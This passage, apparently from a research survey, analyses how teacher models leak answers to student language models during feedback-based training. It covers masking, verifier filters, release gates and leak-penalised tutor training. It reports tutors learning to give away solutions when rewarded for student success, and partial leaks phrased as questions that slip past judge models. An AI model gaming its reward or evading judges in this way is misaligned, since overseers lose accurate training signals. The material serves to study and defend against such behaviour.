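Suppose the answer is an integer from 0 to 999 and every value is equally likely. Identifying it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A teacher that writes "The answer is even and below 250" leaves 125 candidates, an eighth of the original 1,000, and so reveals log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A string search would not flag this message, and a judge looking for a revealed solution might not either.

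Small hints also add up. If the teacher only tells the student whether each attempt is too high or too low, the student can halve the range every time by guessing the middle value. Ten such replies can narrow 1,024 possible answers to one without the student doing any mathematics. The audits of RL²F and of the thirteen open-weight teachers judged messages one at a time, so they would have classed each of these replies as harmless.

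Even a verdict of only "right" or "wrong" gives the student some information. If the answer could be any of 1,000 integers, "wrong" rules out only one, but on a question with four options, three verdicts of "wrong" identify the answer. To measure how much a teacher contributes, a developer therefore has to subtract what the student could have learned from the verifier alone.

In practice, teacher models are more likely to give away a method than a range. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* includes a dialogue in which GPT-OSS-120B teaches Gemma 4 31B to solve a grid puzzle, where the student has to work out a rule from examples. The student had correctly arranged four copies of a shape in a cross but had reflected some of them instead of rotating them. The teacher told it to leave the left copy unchanged and to rotate the top one 90° clockwise, the right one 180° and the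 bottom one 270°. The student's next answer was correct.

The teacher obeyed the ban on giving the final answer, because it did not write out the finished grid. But the hard part of such a puzzle is finding the rule, and the teacher gave that away, so the student only had to apply it. Teo and colleagues found this kind of partial leakage in most messages from models that were under no ban.

A stricter definition would catch more of these cases. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) counts it as leakage if a tutor states part of the answer, an equivalent form, or a key intermediate result that the student was supposed to derive. For 2 × 12, "20 + 4" is a leak. In the running example, a tutor that mentioned 315 would fail this test, while one that asked whether the total included some numbers twice would probably pass. The drawback of a stricter definition is that the judge has to decide which results the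 student was supposed to derive.

### Why rare leaks can matter in training

When a developer uses reinforcement learning, the share of messages that leak matters less than the share of rewarded answers that follow a leak. Let ℓ be the share of retries that follow a leak, and p the student's chance of success on the others. If the student always succeeds after a leak, the share of rewarded retries that are copies is

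ℓ / (ℓ + (1 − ℓ)p).

If 5% of retries follow a leak and all of those succeed, while the rest succeed 10% of the time, then the share of successful retries that follow a leak is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or about 34%. The table gives this share for other assumed values. None of these figures are measurements.

| Retries that follow a leak | Other retries succeed 50% of the time | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
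| 5% | 10% | 34% | 84% |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 3% | 23% |

Leaks therefore matter most on hard problems, where the student rarely succeeds without them and where developers most want feedback to help. A leak rate of 0.3% is negligible if the student often succeeds without leaks, but it could account for almost a quarter of the rewarded retries if the student does so only once in a hundred tries.

The way the training algorithm compares attempts can strengthen this effect. If only the dialogue with a leak succeeds in a group of eight like the one described earlier, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so that dialogue scores about +2.6 and the other seven about −0.4. Without the leak, all eight would have failed and produced no update, so the entire update on such a problem comes from a copied answer.

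The calculation assumes that the student copies every leaked answer and does nothing else useful in those dialogues. Language models can already copy, so rewarding them for it may change them little, and RL²F's student did improve on tasks without a teacher. More plausibly, leaks do harm by wasting the few rewards available on hard problems.

Leaks can also distort comparisons between kinds of feedback. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* compared learners' revisions after ordinary feedback with their revisions after versions built around particular elements. It analyzed the results both with and without the messages that leaked answers. Ordinary feedback led to the most accurate revisions in both analyses, but its advantage over two of the versions was statistically significant only when the leaking messages were included. Excluding those messages also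 shrank the sample, which may partly explain the difference.

### Masking and filters

The simplest defense beyond telling the teacher not to reveal the answer is to delete the answer from its message. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5-mini as a teacher that could see the correct answer. It had to point out the earliest critical error and suggest a fix without revealing the answer. The researchers then scanned each message and masked any text that revealed the answer, following Jiang and colleagues (2025).

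Masking takes little compute and keeps the rest of the message, but it works only on what the scan recognizes. Choi and colleagues define leakage as explicitly revealing the correct answer. If the teacher writes "Subtract 315 from 2,633 to get 2,318," masking the last number leaves the student only one subtraction to do. The mask also shows the student where the answer was.

To prevent this, a developer could also remove the suggested fix, but the student would then learn less. Choi and colleagues tested feedback that identified the error without explaining how to correct it. The table shows percentage accuracy in ordinary multi-turn dialogues.

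| Student and test | Before feedback | After nine rounds, error only | After nine rounds, error and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, graduate-level science | 10.3 | 15.9 | 46.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, graduate-level science | 5.6 | 11.1 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, hard mathematics | 49.2 | 67.0 | 82.8 |

On the science questions, most of the improvement depended on the suggested fix. Some fixes were probably fair explanations and others partial leaks, but we cannot tell them apart from the accuracy figures. Strictly banning decisive steps might make informed feedback much less useful to a small student model that cannot work out the correction itself.

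A developer can also have a second model read each message and discard those that leak the answer. Kadir tested such a verifier on 200 cases written for the test, half of which contained leaks, often disguised. It caught 83% of the leaks and wrongly rejected 4% of the acceptable messages.

The effect of those error rates depends on how common leaks are. Among 1,000 messages with a 5% leak rate, the verifier would remove about 41 of the 50 leaks and 38 good messages. About 0.9% of the remaining messages would still leak. If only 0.3% of the messages leaked, it would remove two or three leaks and 40 good messages, or about 16 good messages for every leak. In training, rejecting good messages mostly takes extra computing time, since the teacher can write another message. A tutor in a live conversation has to send something in place of the rejected reply.

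Rules based on words and numbers can fail much more badly. Kadir wrote rules that caught every leak in one set of 200 cases and wrongly rejected nothing. On the new set, the same rules caught none of the leaks. So a filter's performance on the examples used to design it is poor evidence of how well it will work on new messages from a teacher.

### Release gates

A release gate is a program that checks every reply before the student can read it and sends a prepared substitute if the reply fails. Kadir's strict gate applies tight rules to the text, while the hybrid gate combines looser rules with the verifier. The table gives the results for the 599 prompts, with helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 2. The last row shows a program with no gate that always writes a hint about a subgoal.

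| Tutor | Replies replaced | Flagged by at least two judges | Flagged by any judge | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, no gate | 0 | 181 | 392 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 3.5, strict gate | 581 | 0 | 237 | 1.30 |
| Gemini 3.5, hybrid gate | 505 | 14 | 248 | 1.38 |
| Subgoal hints from a program | 0 | 0 | 54 | 1.37 |

The strict gate removed every leak that two judges agreed on, but it did so by replacing 97% of the replies, so the judges mostly rated prepared substitutes. The program that never used a language model was slightly more helpful and drew far fewer flags. The verifier also added no reliable benefit, since the hybrid gate's rules alone had left 11 majority flags after 503 replacements.

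Kadir then tested the gate on the 480 dialogues mentioned above, which covered 40 new problems. Leaks flagged by at least two judges fell from 42 to 8, and one of the eight was in a dialogue that had been acceptable before the gate changed it. The gate replaced 42% of the tutor's replies, and average helpfulness fell by 0.19. A gate can therefore reduce leaks without replacing almost every reply, but the student loses some useful help.

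These gates mainly check whether a reply reveals too much. The gate in *Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) checks what the student could work out after reading it. It represents the solution as a graph, where each node is an intermediate result and each arrow shows that one result depends on another. It also keeps a ledger of the results and methods the tutor has already shown each learner.

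Let D be the set of disclosed results and M the set of methods that the tutor has demonstrated. The set C of results the student could now derive is the smallest set that satisfies

C = D ∪ {v : the method for v is in M, and every result v depends on is in C}.

The gate withholds a reply if C would include the final answer or more than a fraction τ of the steps the student has not yet shown it can do.

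The running example has five results: 1,683, 950, 315, the uncorrected total of 2,633, and 2,318. If the tutor states only 315 to a student that has done nothing yet, C contains one of the five, and with τ set to 0.5 the gate releases the reply. If the tutor instead works through the same kind of problem for multiples of 4 and 6, its reply contains none of the five numbers but demonstrates every method the student needs, so C grows to include 2,318 and the gate withholds the reply.

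It is debatable whether this should count as leakage, since teachers often explain a method with a similar problem, and Kadir's system permits such examples. The rule can also be too permissive. The gate would probably release "Subtract the sum of the multiples of 15 from your total", which supplies the decisive step, because it states no result and demonstrates no complete solution.

Muttineni and colleagues tested the gate with two small tutors on 60 arithmetic word problems. Worked examples with different numbers gave away the solution in 58% of attempts with one tutor and 100% with the other, and a gate that kept no record of earlier sessions did not change these rates. The ledger reduced them to 8% and 18%. Scripted students who asked for ordinary help still completed 98% of the problems.

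Most of the remaining leaks came from the model that turns each problem into a graph. When the tutors built the graphs themselves, the leak rates with the ledger were 20% and 43%. Using a 7-billion-parameter model for this step instead produced the lower figures. Four-step arithmetic is also a favorable case. A proof can have many valid structures, and a gate that has only one of them to check against could miss a leak that follows another.

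The choice of τ sets the balance between secrecy and help. In a simulation with longer problems and help spread over twelve sessions, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.25 reduced leakage from 24.6% to 13.6%. The share of problems that a weak but honest student completed also fell, from 94.0% to 85.9%.

### Tutors trained with a penalty for leaking

Filters and gates correct a teacher after it has written a bad message. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues instead trained the teacher to write better ones. Their tutor, Qwen2.5-7B, held conversations with a fixed student, Llama-3.1-8B, about mathematics problems of medium to high difficulty. At the end of each conversation it received the reward

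r = r_sol − λ(1 − r_ped).

Here r_sol is the share of the student's final attempts that are correct, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The term r_ped is 1 if every model judge accepts the whole conversation as helpful and free of leaks, and 0 otherwise.

If a student would succeed 40% of the time after an honest conversation and 100% of the time after a leak, leaking raises the tutor's reward by 0.6 before any penalty. With λ at 0.5, the tutor gains by leaking even if the judges detect every leak. With λ above 1 and perfect judges, the tutor never gains by leaking, because r_sol cannot exceed 1. But if the judges detect only one leak in ten, a λ of 1.5 gives an average penalty of 0.15, and the tutor again gains by leaking.

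The table shows the results on 500 new problems, with a judge from a different model family. The gain is the rise in the student's success rate after the conversation.

| Tutor | Gain (points) | Conversations that leaked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 |
| Trained, λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4 |
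| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash (Google's tutoring model) | 4.3 | 0.9 |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution in nine out of ten conversations. The same happened when Cetin and colleagues removed the penalty from their teacher, although this tutor had to find the solutions itself. With the largest penalty, leaks fell to 5.4% and the gain fell to 21.2 points. The results for penalties in between do not fall steadily, so differences between neighboring values of λ may be partly due to chance.

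The 15-point drop overstates the loss of useful help, because part of the 36.2-point gain was copying. A student that has been told the answer can repeat it in its final attempts. The untrained tutor, which had only instructions, is a fairer comparison. It leaked answers often and wasn't very useful, while the trained tutor leaked much less and helped more.

The method has two weaknesses. First, the tutor learns to avoid what the judges reject, so partial leaks that they accept may survive. Some of the tutors with low penalties gave students parts of the answer phrased as questions. Using a different judge for the test guards against faults specific to one model, but not against leaks that both would accept. Second, a heavy penalty can make a tutor too cautious. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues removed r_sol and rewarded only the judges' approval, the gain fell to 7.6 points. They suggest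 that LearnLM's small gain has a similar cause.

A developer who needs a tutor trained with a penalty for leaking answers has to train that tutor before training the student, which removes some of the appeal of using a frozen copy.

### An audit that could settle the dispute

A decisive audit would start with the dialogues used for training. Researchers would have the same teacher comment on each wrong attempt three times: without privileged information, with the final answer, and with the full solution. Since only the privileged information would differ, they could separate leaks caused by access from leaks by a teacher that had solved the problem itself. They would report leak rates per message, per dialogue and per rewarded retry.

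People who did not know which version they were reading would then check a sample, including messages the automatic detector had not flagged. The sample has to be large, because even if they found no leaks in 1,000 unflagged messages, they could say with 95% confidence only that the leak rate among such messages was below about 0.3%.

Partial leaks need a measure that does not depend on a judge's idea of a fair hint. One possibility is to make the student answer immediately, without further reasoning, and compare the probability it gives to the correct answer s before and after the feedback:

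log₂ [π_S(s | x, h, a, f) / π_S(s | x, h, a)].

If feedback raises the probability of the correct answer from 1/1,000 to 1/125, it has supplied 3 bits. Feedback that starts a useful line of thought should help mainly when the student has time to reason, while a message that contains the answer should help immediately. The measure would still count a good hint as a leak if the student could do the remaining step without reasoning.

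The last step would be to train two students and test both without a teacher. Researchers would remove the dialogues with full or partial leaks from one student's training data, and remove the same number of successful dialogues without leaks, on equally hard problems, from the other's. If the two did equally well, leaks at that rate would do little harm and an instruction would be enough. If the student trained without leaks did clearly better, developers would have a reason to use filters or a specially trained teacher.

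## Whether students use the feedback or merely try again

Even when a teacher leaks none of the answer, a higher score after feedback does not prove that the feedback helped, because the student might have solved the problem on a second try without it.

### Four explanations for a higher score

Suppose a verifier rejects a student's first attempt to add up the multiples of 3 or 5 below 100 and accepts its second. The table lists four possible reasons and a control for each.

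| Reason for the success | What happened | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected mistake | A comment about repeated numbers led the student to subtract 315 | Replace the comment with one of the same form that has no information about the attempt |
| Copied answer | The comment contained 2,318 | Remove leaking messages, or test the student on a new problem with the teacher's words hidden |
| Another random attempt | The student would have found 2,318 on its second try anyway | Allow the same number of attempts without feedback |
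| Repaired format | The student had found 2,318 the first time but had not put it where the verifier looks | Accept correct answers in any format, or comment only on the format |

Retrying alone can produce large gains. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1 on every problem, a student solves about 10% of the problems on the first attempt and about 65% within ten, without learning anything from its failures.

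In a retry control, the student can either start again from the question alone or see its failed attempt and revise it. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) shows that the choice matters. It used 290 cases in which one of three small programming models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) had failed a problem eight times. The models then had four more attempts under several conditions. Starting afresh solved 26 cases, while showing the model its failed code solved only 8. Adding facts from the failed tests to the code raised this to 26, and adding generic bullet points in the same layout raised it to 11.

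The test results were therefore more useful than a placebo, but they only made up for the harm of showing the model its own bad code. A developer who compared only the 26 with the 8 would conclude that feedback had tripled the success rate. In a small separate sample, the placebo did better than the test results, and larger models may behave differently. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared repair with fresh attempts in seven models and found that the better choice depended on the model.

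Feedback does help on other tasks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised flawed responses with or without seeing a user's complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. Most of the large model's success therefore did not depend on the feedback, compared with about half of the small model's.

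### When the only message is "wrong"

A bare verdict can also change a student's behavior. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that adding an explicit feedback prompt to five-turn training improved peak performance by more than 8%. The verdict does not have to be true. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini and o4-mini gained more on mathematics when every answer was called incorrect than when every answer was called correct. The method also used a form of majority voting, so the false verdicts may not explain the whole gain.

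False verdicts can also do harm. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model for chemistry problems that received the same feedback whether or not its answer was correct. When told it was wrong, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and repaired only about 6% of its wrong ones. The feedback lowered the model's accuracy by 3.2 to 3.7 points after the first stage of training and by 8.7 to 9.2 points after the third.

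This is the risk of sycophancy discussed earlier. Experiments in which the teacher comments only on wrong answers, as in RL²F, cannot detect it.

### Thirteen students and thirteen teachers

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* compares feedback with retries on a larger scale. It tested thirteen models, with 1 to 120 billion parameters, in every combination of student and teacher. The students had up to ten attempts at problems in olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH), competitive programming (Codeforces), language puzzles (Linguini) and grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

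The teachers had no reference answers here, but they were given test results for programs and an automatic report on errors in the grids, so they had some privileged information on those two tasks. Both models had access to only the previous turn.

In the retry control, the student was given its previous attempt and an instruction to produce a corrected solution. In the self-feedback condition, the same model acted as both student and teacher. The table shows the average gain in percentage points from the first attempt to the tenth. "Best teacher" means the teacher with which each student reached its highest final accuracy.

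| Task | Retries without feedback | Self-feedback | Average over all teachers | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 27.2 | 35.1 |
| Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 10.7 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 17.8 | 23.1 |

On Omni-MATH, retries without feedback produced more than half of the gain that students made with their best teachers. Self-feedback added only four points on average. Compared with plain retries, it raised the final accuracy of six students, lowered that of six others and left one unchanged. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 34.4% to 62.9%, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 67.8% to 61.5%.

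With the best teachers, students gained about 16 points more than from retries alone. Choosing the best of thirteen teachers after the fact exaggerates this figure, because some will look good by luck. If all the teachers were equally good, luck could account for roughly four points at most on 512 problems. Good feedback therefore seems to help with mathematics, but the average teacher's 7.6-point advantage over retries better indicates what an arbitrary teacher would add.

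Some of the gain may also come from fixing the format of answers. Qwen3.5-27B solved only 12% to 14% of the Omni-MATH problems on its first attempt, less than half the rate of the much smaller Gemma 4 E2B. After ten attempts without feedback, it had solved 61.7%. A model that strong could probably do the mathematics from the start. Its early attempts may have reached the 8,192-token limit before giving an answer, in which case a second attempt could finish the work.

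The ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles show a clearer problem. Gemma 4 31B solved 10.5% of them at its first attempt in the retry condition and 53.3% in the self-feedback condition. The first attempt comes before any feedback, so the two figures should be about the same. Some other difference between the runs must have caused the gap, so the comparison is unreliable.

The researchers recommend checking for a large jump at the second attempt, which can signal a formatting problem. In their data, the second attempt accounted for 31% to 58% of the total gain. Plain retries also help most at the start, when the easier unsolved problems remain, so a large jump doesn't prove that formatting was the problem.

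### How much depends on the student

The researchers also asked whether the student or the teacher had more influence on the gain. The simplest model of the gain for student s with teacher t is

gain(s, t) = m + u_s + v_t + e_st,

where m is the overall average, u_s is the student's effect, v_t is the teacher's effect and e_st is what remains. If students vary widely and teachers have similar effects, u_s will explain most of the variation. The table gives the share that each role explained, along with the average difference in a student's final accuracy between its best and worst teachers.

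| Task | Explained by student | Explained by teacher | Best minus worst teacher (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 85.8% | 9.3% | 15.8 |
| Codeforces | 82.7% | 9.7% | 16.3 |
| Linguini | 79.9% | 13.2% | 11.7 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 96.3% | 1.2% | 9.0 |

The paper's main text gives slightly different ranges, 77.1% to 96.5% for students and 1.3% to 12.4% for teachers, but the conclusion is the same. The choice of teacher still matters once a developer has chosen a student, since it can change the final accuracy by up to 16 points.

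However, these shares do not directly measure how much students use the feedback. The gain includes whatever the student would have achieved by merely retrying, and that part depends on the student alone. A student that often runs out of tokens and then recovers will have a large u_s even if it ignores every comment. The shares also depend on which models the researchers included. With students of similar ability, the teacher would probably explain more of the variation.

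A better measure of uptake is the gain with feedback minus the gain from retrying without it. On Omni-MATH, Llama-3.1-8B gained 40.8 points with its best teacher and 15.2 without feedback, so 25.6 points depended on the feedback. GPT-OSS-120B gained 15.0 and 14.3, a difference of 0.7. Across the thirteen students, the difference ranged from 0.7 to 33.8 points, so students seem to vary in how much they benefit from feedback. The small differences may partly reflect a ceiling, because the four highest-scoring students all finished between 69% and 73%.

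The results also support the earlier finding that uptake is partly separate from problem-solving ability. On Codeforces, Gemma 4 31B started behind GPT-OSS-120B, at 58% compared with about 69%, but with their best teachers Gemma finished ahead, at 93.0% compared with 86.5%. Gemma solved 83% of the problems it had failed at first, and GPT-OSS-120B solved 57% of those it had failed.

### Accurate feedback that does not work

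If students improve little because they don't use feedback well, they should still fail when the teacher knows the answer. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three Llama models and on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks included competition mathematics, science, general knowledge and five-digit multiplication.

The student answered a question and, if the answer was wrong, received feedback and tried again, up to ten times. It could see all its earlier answers and the feedback on them. The main teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, had the correct answer and, when the task included one, a full solution. A filter masked the final answer in the feedback. For ordinary multiplication, it also masked the intermediate products so that the student could not get the answer just by adding them.

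Accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then leveled off. Jiang and colleagues compared the final accuracy with a target, their estimate of what a student would score if it made full use of the feedback. On AIME 2024, even the best models remained 15% to 25% below the target. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gap was 3% to 8%. No model exceeded 20% on a base-16 version of the multiplication task.

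Better feedback raised scores. On AIME, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% with GPT-4.1 mini's feedback and 46.6% when told only that its answer was wrong, a difference of eight questions. On GPQA, the figures were 96.5% and 85.9%.

The second GPQA figure is surprisingly low, since three rejections are enough to identify the answer to a question with four options. The models often repeated the same one or two options even though the prompt included their earlier failures. They did not make full use of the verdict, let alone the more detailed comments.

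Some of this repetition may come from running the Llama models at temperature 0, a setting that always selects the most likely next token. Jiang and colleagues tried raising the temperature after each failure, which had little effect. They then generated 25 answers per round and discarded those the student had already tried. This helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target on every dataset tested.

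### Why students resist feedback

Jiang and colleagues had o4-mini classify the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still failed after ten rounds, to find out whether the teacher was at fault. Depending on the task and the version of Claude, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to the student not following good feedback, and up to 31% to poor feedback. Two people checked a sample of 50 errors per task, and their labels agreed with o4-mini's 96% of the time.

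The highest percentages are based on very few failures, because AIME has only thirty questions and Claude answered many of them correctly. More importantly, "failure to follow feedback" can describe both a student that ignores a comment and one that tries to follow it but lacks the mathematical skill, such as a student that correctly splits a multiplication into parts and then miscalculates one of them.

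Some comments were also accurate but of little use. When asked which of four crops began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama-4-Scout chose wheat. GPT-4.1 mini told it to look for a cereal that researchers had targeted earlier, but gave no historical fact that pointed to another crop, and the student chose wheat again. Jiang and colleagues count this as resistance, and the student did keep its answer despite a clear rejection. But the comment is close to a backward-built hint, since it mainly told the student that the answer key had a different crop.

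Access to the answer did not always prevent errors in the feedback either. In a question about an unpaid insurance premium, the correct argument for the homeowner was that the insurer had an independent duty to pay. GPT-4.1 mini had access to this argument, but its feedback repeatedly emphasized that an insurer's duty usually depends on payment of the premium, which led the student away from the answer.

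Jiang and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **Overconfidence.** High token probabilities predicted whether the first answer was correct, but not how much the student would improve.
- **Familiar subjects.** On questions about well-known and obscure people and things, the popularity of the subject had no consistent relation to improvement.
- **Difficulty.** Llama-4-Scout initially solved 2.2% of five-digit multiplications and 0.9% of six-digit ones, but it improved more on the six-digit problems.
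- **Unusually hard questions.** The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. Only 2 of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one model failed were failures for all three.

None of these explains the plateau, whose cause remains unknown. The experiments do show that improving the teacher can have limited value. Suppose a teacher correctly identifies 90% of mistakes and the student fixes half of those. One round of feedback then removes 45% of mistakes. A perfect teacher would raise this to only 50%, while a student that fixed 80% of the mistakes identified by the original teacher would raise it to 72%.

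This supports the case for training students to use feedback, which Jiang and colleagues suggested as a next step but did not try. Klissarov and colleagues did this the following year with RL²F, and the gains carried over to tasks outside mathematics. However, the students in *Feedback Friction* are models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may use feedback better without special training.

### Removing leaked answers from a study of people

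*Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* examined similar questions with human learners. In the study, 321 Japanese high school students answered seven multiple-choice biology questions. After a wrong answer, they read feedback that GPT-5 had written in advance and tried again. The ordinary version said whether the answer was correct and explained the gap in the learner's reasoning. Each of five other versions added highlighted keywords, concrete steps, advanced knowledge, fuller coverage or encouragement.

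The researchers judged that 29 of the 222 messages, or 13%, indirectly gave away the answer. Eighteen of these were in the versions with concrete steps or fuller coverage. The table shows the percentage of learners' first revisions that were correct, including and excluding revisions made in response to those 29 messages.

| Feedback | All messages | Without leaking messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.7 | 64.2 |
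| Keywords | 53.0 | 58.2 |
| Concrete steps | 49.0 | 46.9 |
| Advanced knowledge | 52.1 | 52.1 |
| Fuller coverage | 53.2 | 52.9 |
| Encouragement | 46.6 | 48.6 |

Without the leaks, ordinary feedback's advantages over the keyword version and over fuller coverage were no longer significant, though the second was borderline (p = 0.061). Ordinary feedback remained significantly better than the other three versions.

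For keywords and encouragement, accuracy rose when the leaks were removed. The published counts imply that about 51% of first revisions after a leaking message were correct, compared with 54% after the other messages. This does not mean that leaks are useless, because they were particularly common in matching questions, which may have been harder, and none of the messages stated the answer outright.

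The effect of a leak also depends on how many learners see it. Only two of the keyword messages leaked, but 51 of the 204 revisions in that version followed one of them. Across the whole study, 13% of the messages leaked, but 18% of first revisions followed a leak.

The study had no group that tried again without feedback. The seven questions had 37 options, or about five each, so a learner who guessed among the remaining options would be right roughly a quarter of the time. Learners did much better than that with all six versions of the feedback, but some would have corrected themselves without help. The comparison is therefore good evidence about which style of feedback works best for immediate revision, but weaker evidence about how much any style helps.

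### How to separate skill from copying

Revisions made immediately after feedback cannot show whether a learner will manage without it. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports an experiment in which 129 learners received GPT-4's comments on their C# programs along with the usual compiler messages, while 128 received only the compiler messages. Almost all the benefits of GPT-4's comments disappeared when the researchers took them away.

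Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, built a test of this kind into the training of a tutor model. After a dialogue about one problem, the student attempts a variant with different numbers or a different story. It can still see its own side of the dialogue, but the word "(hidden)" replaces everything the tutor wrote. If p_pre is the student's success rate on the variant without the dialogue and p_post is its rate afterwards, the tutor's reward for an improvement is based on

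(p_post − p_pre) / (1 − p_pre).

For example, a student that improves from 4 correct answers in 16 to 10 in 16 has made half of the possible gain. In the running example, the variant might ask for the multiples of 4 or 6 below 120. The number 2,318 would not help with that problem, but a student that wrote "count shared multiples only once" in its own notes could reuse that idea.

The test makes it pointless to copy an answer, but it does not stop the tutor from giving one. Without a separate penalty, the tutor gave the solution in 61% of dialogues, and the student's measured gain was the same. Macina and colleagues explain that giving the solution no longer raised the reward but did not lower it either. A student can also restate the tutor's method in its own words and keep it in its notes. A good result on a new problem therefore shows that the student has something it can reuse, but not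 whether the student worked it out or the tutor supplied it.

This test does not change the student's weights, and neither did INT-BENCH, where one earlier dialogue did not reliably help the student with a new problem. To find out what training on many dialogues does, researchers have to compare students trained with and without the leaks.

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with worked solutions. Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to 935 mathematics problems twice, once without the answer and once with the answer and an instruction to reason towards it. The researchers kept only the solutions that reached the correct answer and trained one copy of the model on each set. The results are percentage accuracy on problems that neither copy had trained on.

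| Test | Trained on solutions written without the answer | Trained on solutions written with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (olympiad level) | 71.7 | 44.4 |

The untrained model scored 95.2% on MATH-500. Training on solutions written without the answer did not hurt its score, while training on solutions written with the answer lowered it by 16 points. The solutions written with the answer were shorter, but this did not cause the drop, because the model still scored 95.0% when Lee and colleagues trained it on the other solutions cut to match. The model trained on solutions written with the answer also failed to finish more often, giving no usable answer to 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4%.

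These figures do not predict the harm from leaked dialogues, because the student here learned to imitate text by a writer that knew the answer, whereas in RL²F the student learns from its own replies. Measuring that harm would require comparing a student trained with leaked dialogues to one trained without them, as proposed earlier.

That comparison would be more informative if both students were tested on new problems under three conditions: a single attempt, several attempts without feedback, and the same number of attempts with comments from a teacher that does not have the answer. Single attempts would show whether training had improved their problem solving. The difference between the other two conditions would show how well they use feedback. If the student trained on leaked answers had mostly learned to look for answers in the comments, it should do about as well as the other student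 when the teacher leaks answers, but gain less from comments that don't contain them.

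## Which privileged information helps and which harms

A teacher may see a final answer, a full solution, test results or the hidden state of an environment. How useful each is depends partly on how it reaches the student. A teacher that writes feedback can decide what to pass on. In distillation, anything in the teacher's context can change the probabilities it assigns to every token, so even text about a different problem can affect the student. Results from one setting therefore don't reliably predict results in the other.

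### Written feedback with and without the answer

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* tests this directly for written feedback, with each of four Gemma 4 models teaching all four, itself included. The researchers ran the dialogues with teachers that had no reference and again with teachers that had the final answer. On Omni-MATH, they also tested giving teachers the full solution. On Codeforces, the teachers already had test results, and the researchers added a correct program. The teacher and student could both see up to five earlier turns.

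The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over the ten attempts, counting a problem as solved from its first correct attempt onwards. The last column is the gain divided by the gap that remained to 100%.

| Task | Added information | Without it | With it | Share of shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguini | Answer | 15.1 | 33.1 | 21% |
| Omni-MATH | Answer | 42.8 | 47.5 | 8% |
| Omni-MATH | Full solution | 42.8 | 47.1 | 8% |
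| ARC-AGI-1 | Answer | 30.3 | 32.8 | 4% |
| Codeforces | Correct program | 54.7 | 55.6 | 2% |

The effect is large only on the language puzzles in Linguini, where accuracy after the tenth attempt rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. On Omni-MATH, giving the teachers the full solution worked no better than giving them the answer alone, so they either could work out the steps themselves or made little use of them.

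The difference probably depends on how well the teachers could solve the problems unaided. Gemma 4 31B, the best of the four, solved only about 10% of the Linguini puzzles on its first attempt, so a teacher without the answer was usually guessing. On Codeforces, the same model solved 58% of the problems on its first attempt, and the test results already showed where a program failed.

On two of the tasks, a longer record of the dialogue raised accuracy more than access to the answer did. Letting both models see five earlier turns instead of one raised average accuracy by 9.4 points on Omni-MATH and 12.3 points on Codeforces. On Codeforces, the gain was about 21 points when the teacher was a better problem-solver than the student and about 5 points otherwise. This is consistent with the teacher using the record to diagnose repeated mistakes, but the student could also see the longer record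 and may have benefited from it directly.

Leakage could explain part of the Linguini gain. When the model giving feedback didn't have the answer, 80.5% of the puzzles were still unsolved after ten attempts. At a leak rate of 5% per message, the upper limit in the audit described earlier, 37% of those puzzles would contain a leak. That is 30% of all puzzles, more than the whole gain of 27 points. At a leak rate of 1%, leaks would account for about 7 points.

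The Omni-MATH result makes the higher figure unlikely. If teachers leaked equally often on both tasks, leaks should have removed a similar share of the shortfall on each. Only 8% of the shortfall on Omni-MATH was removed in total, so most of the 21% removed on Linguini would have to come from something particular to language puzzles.

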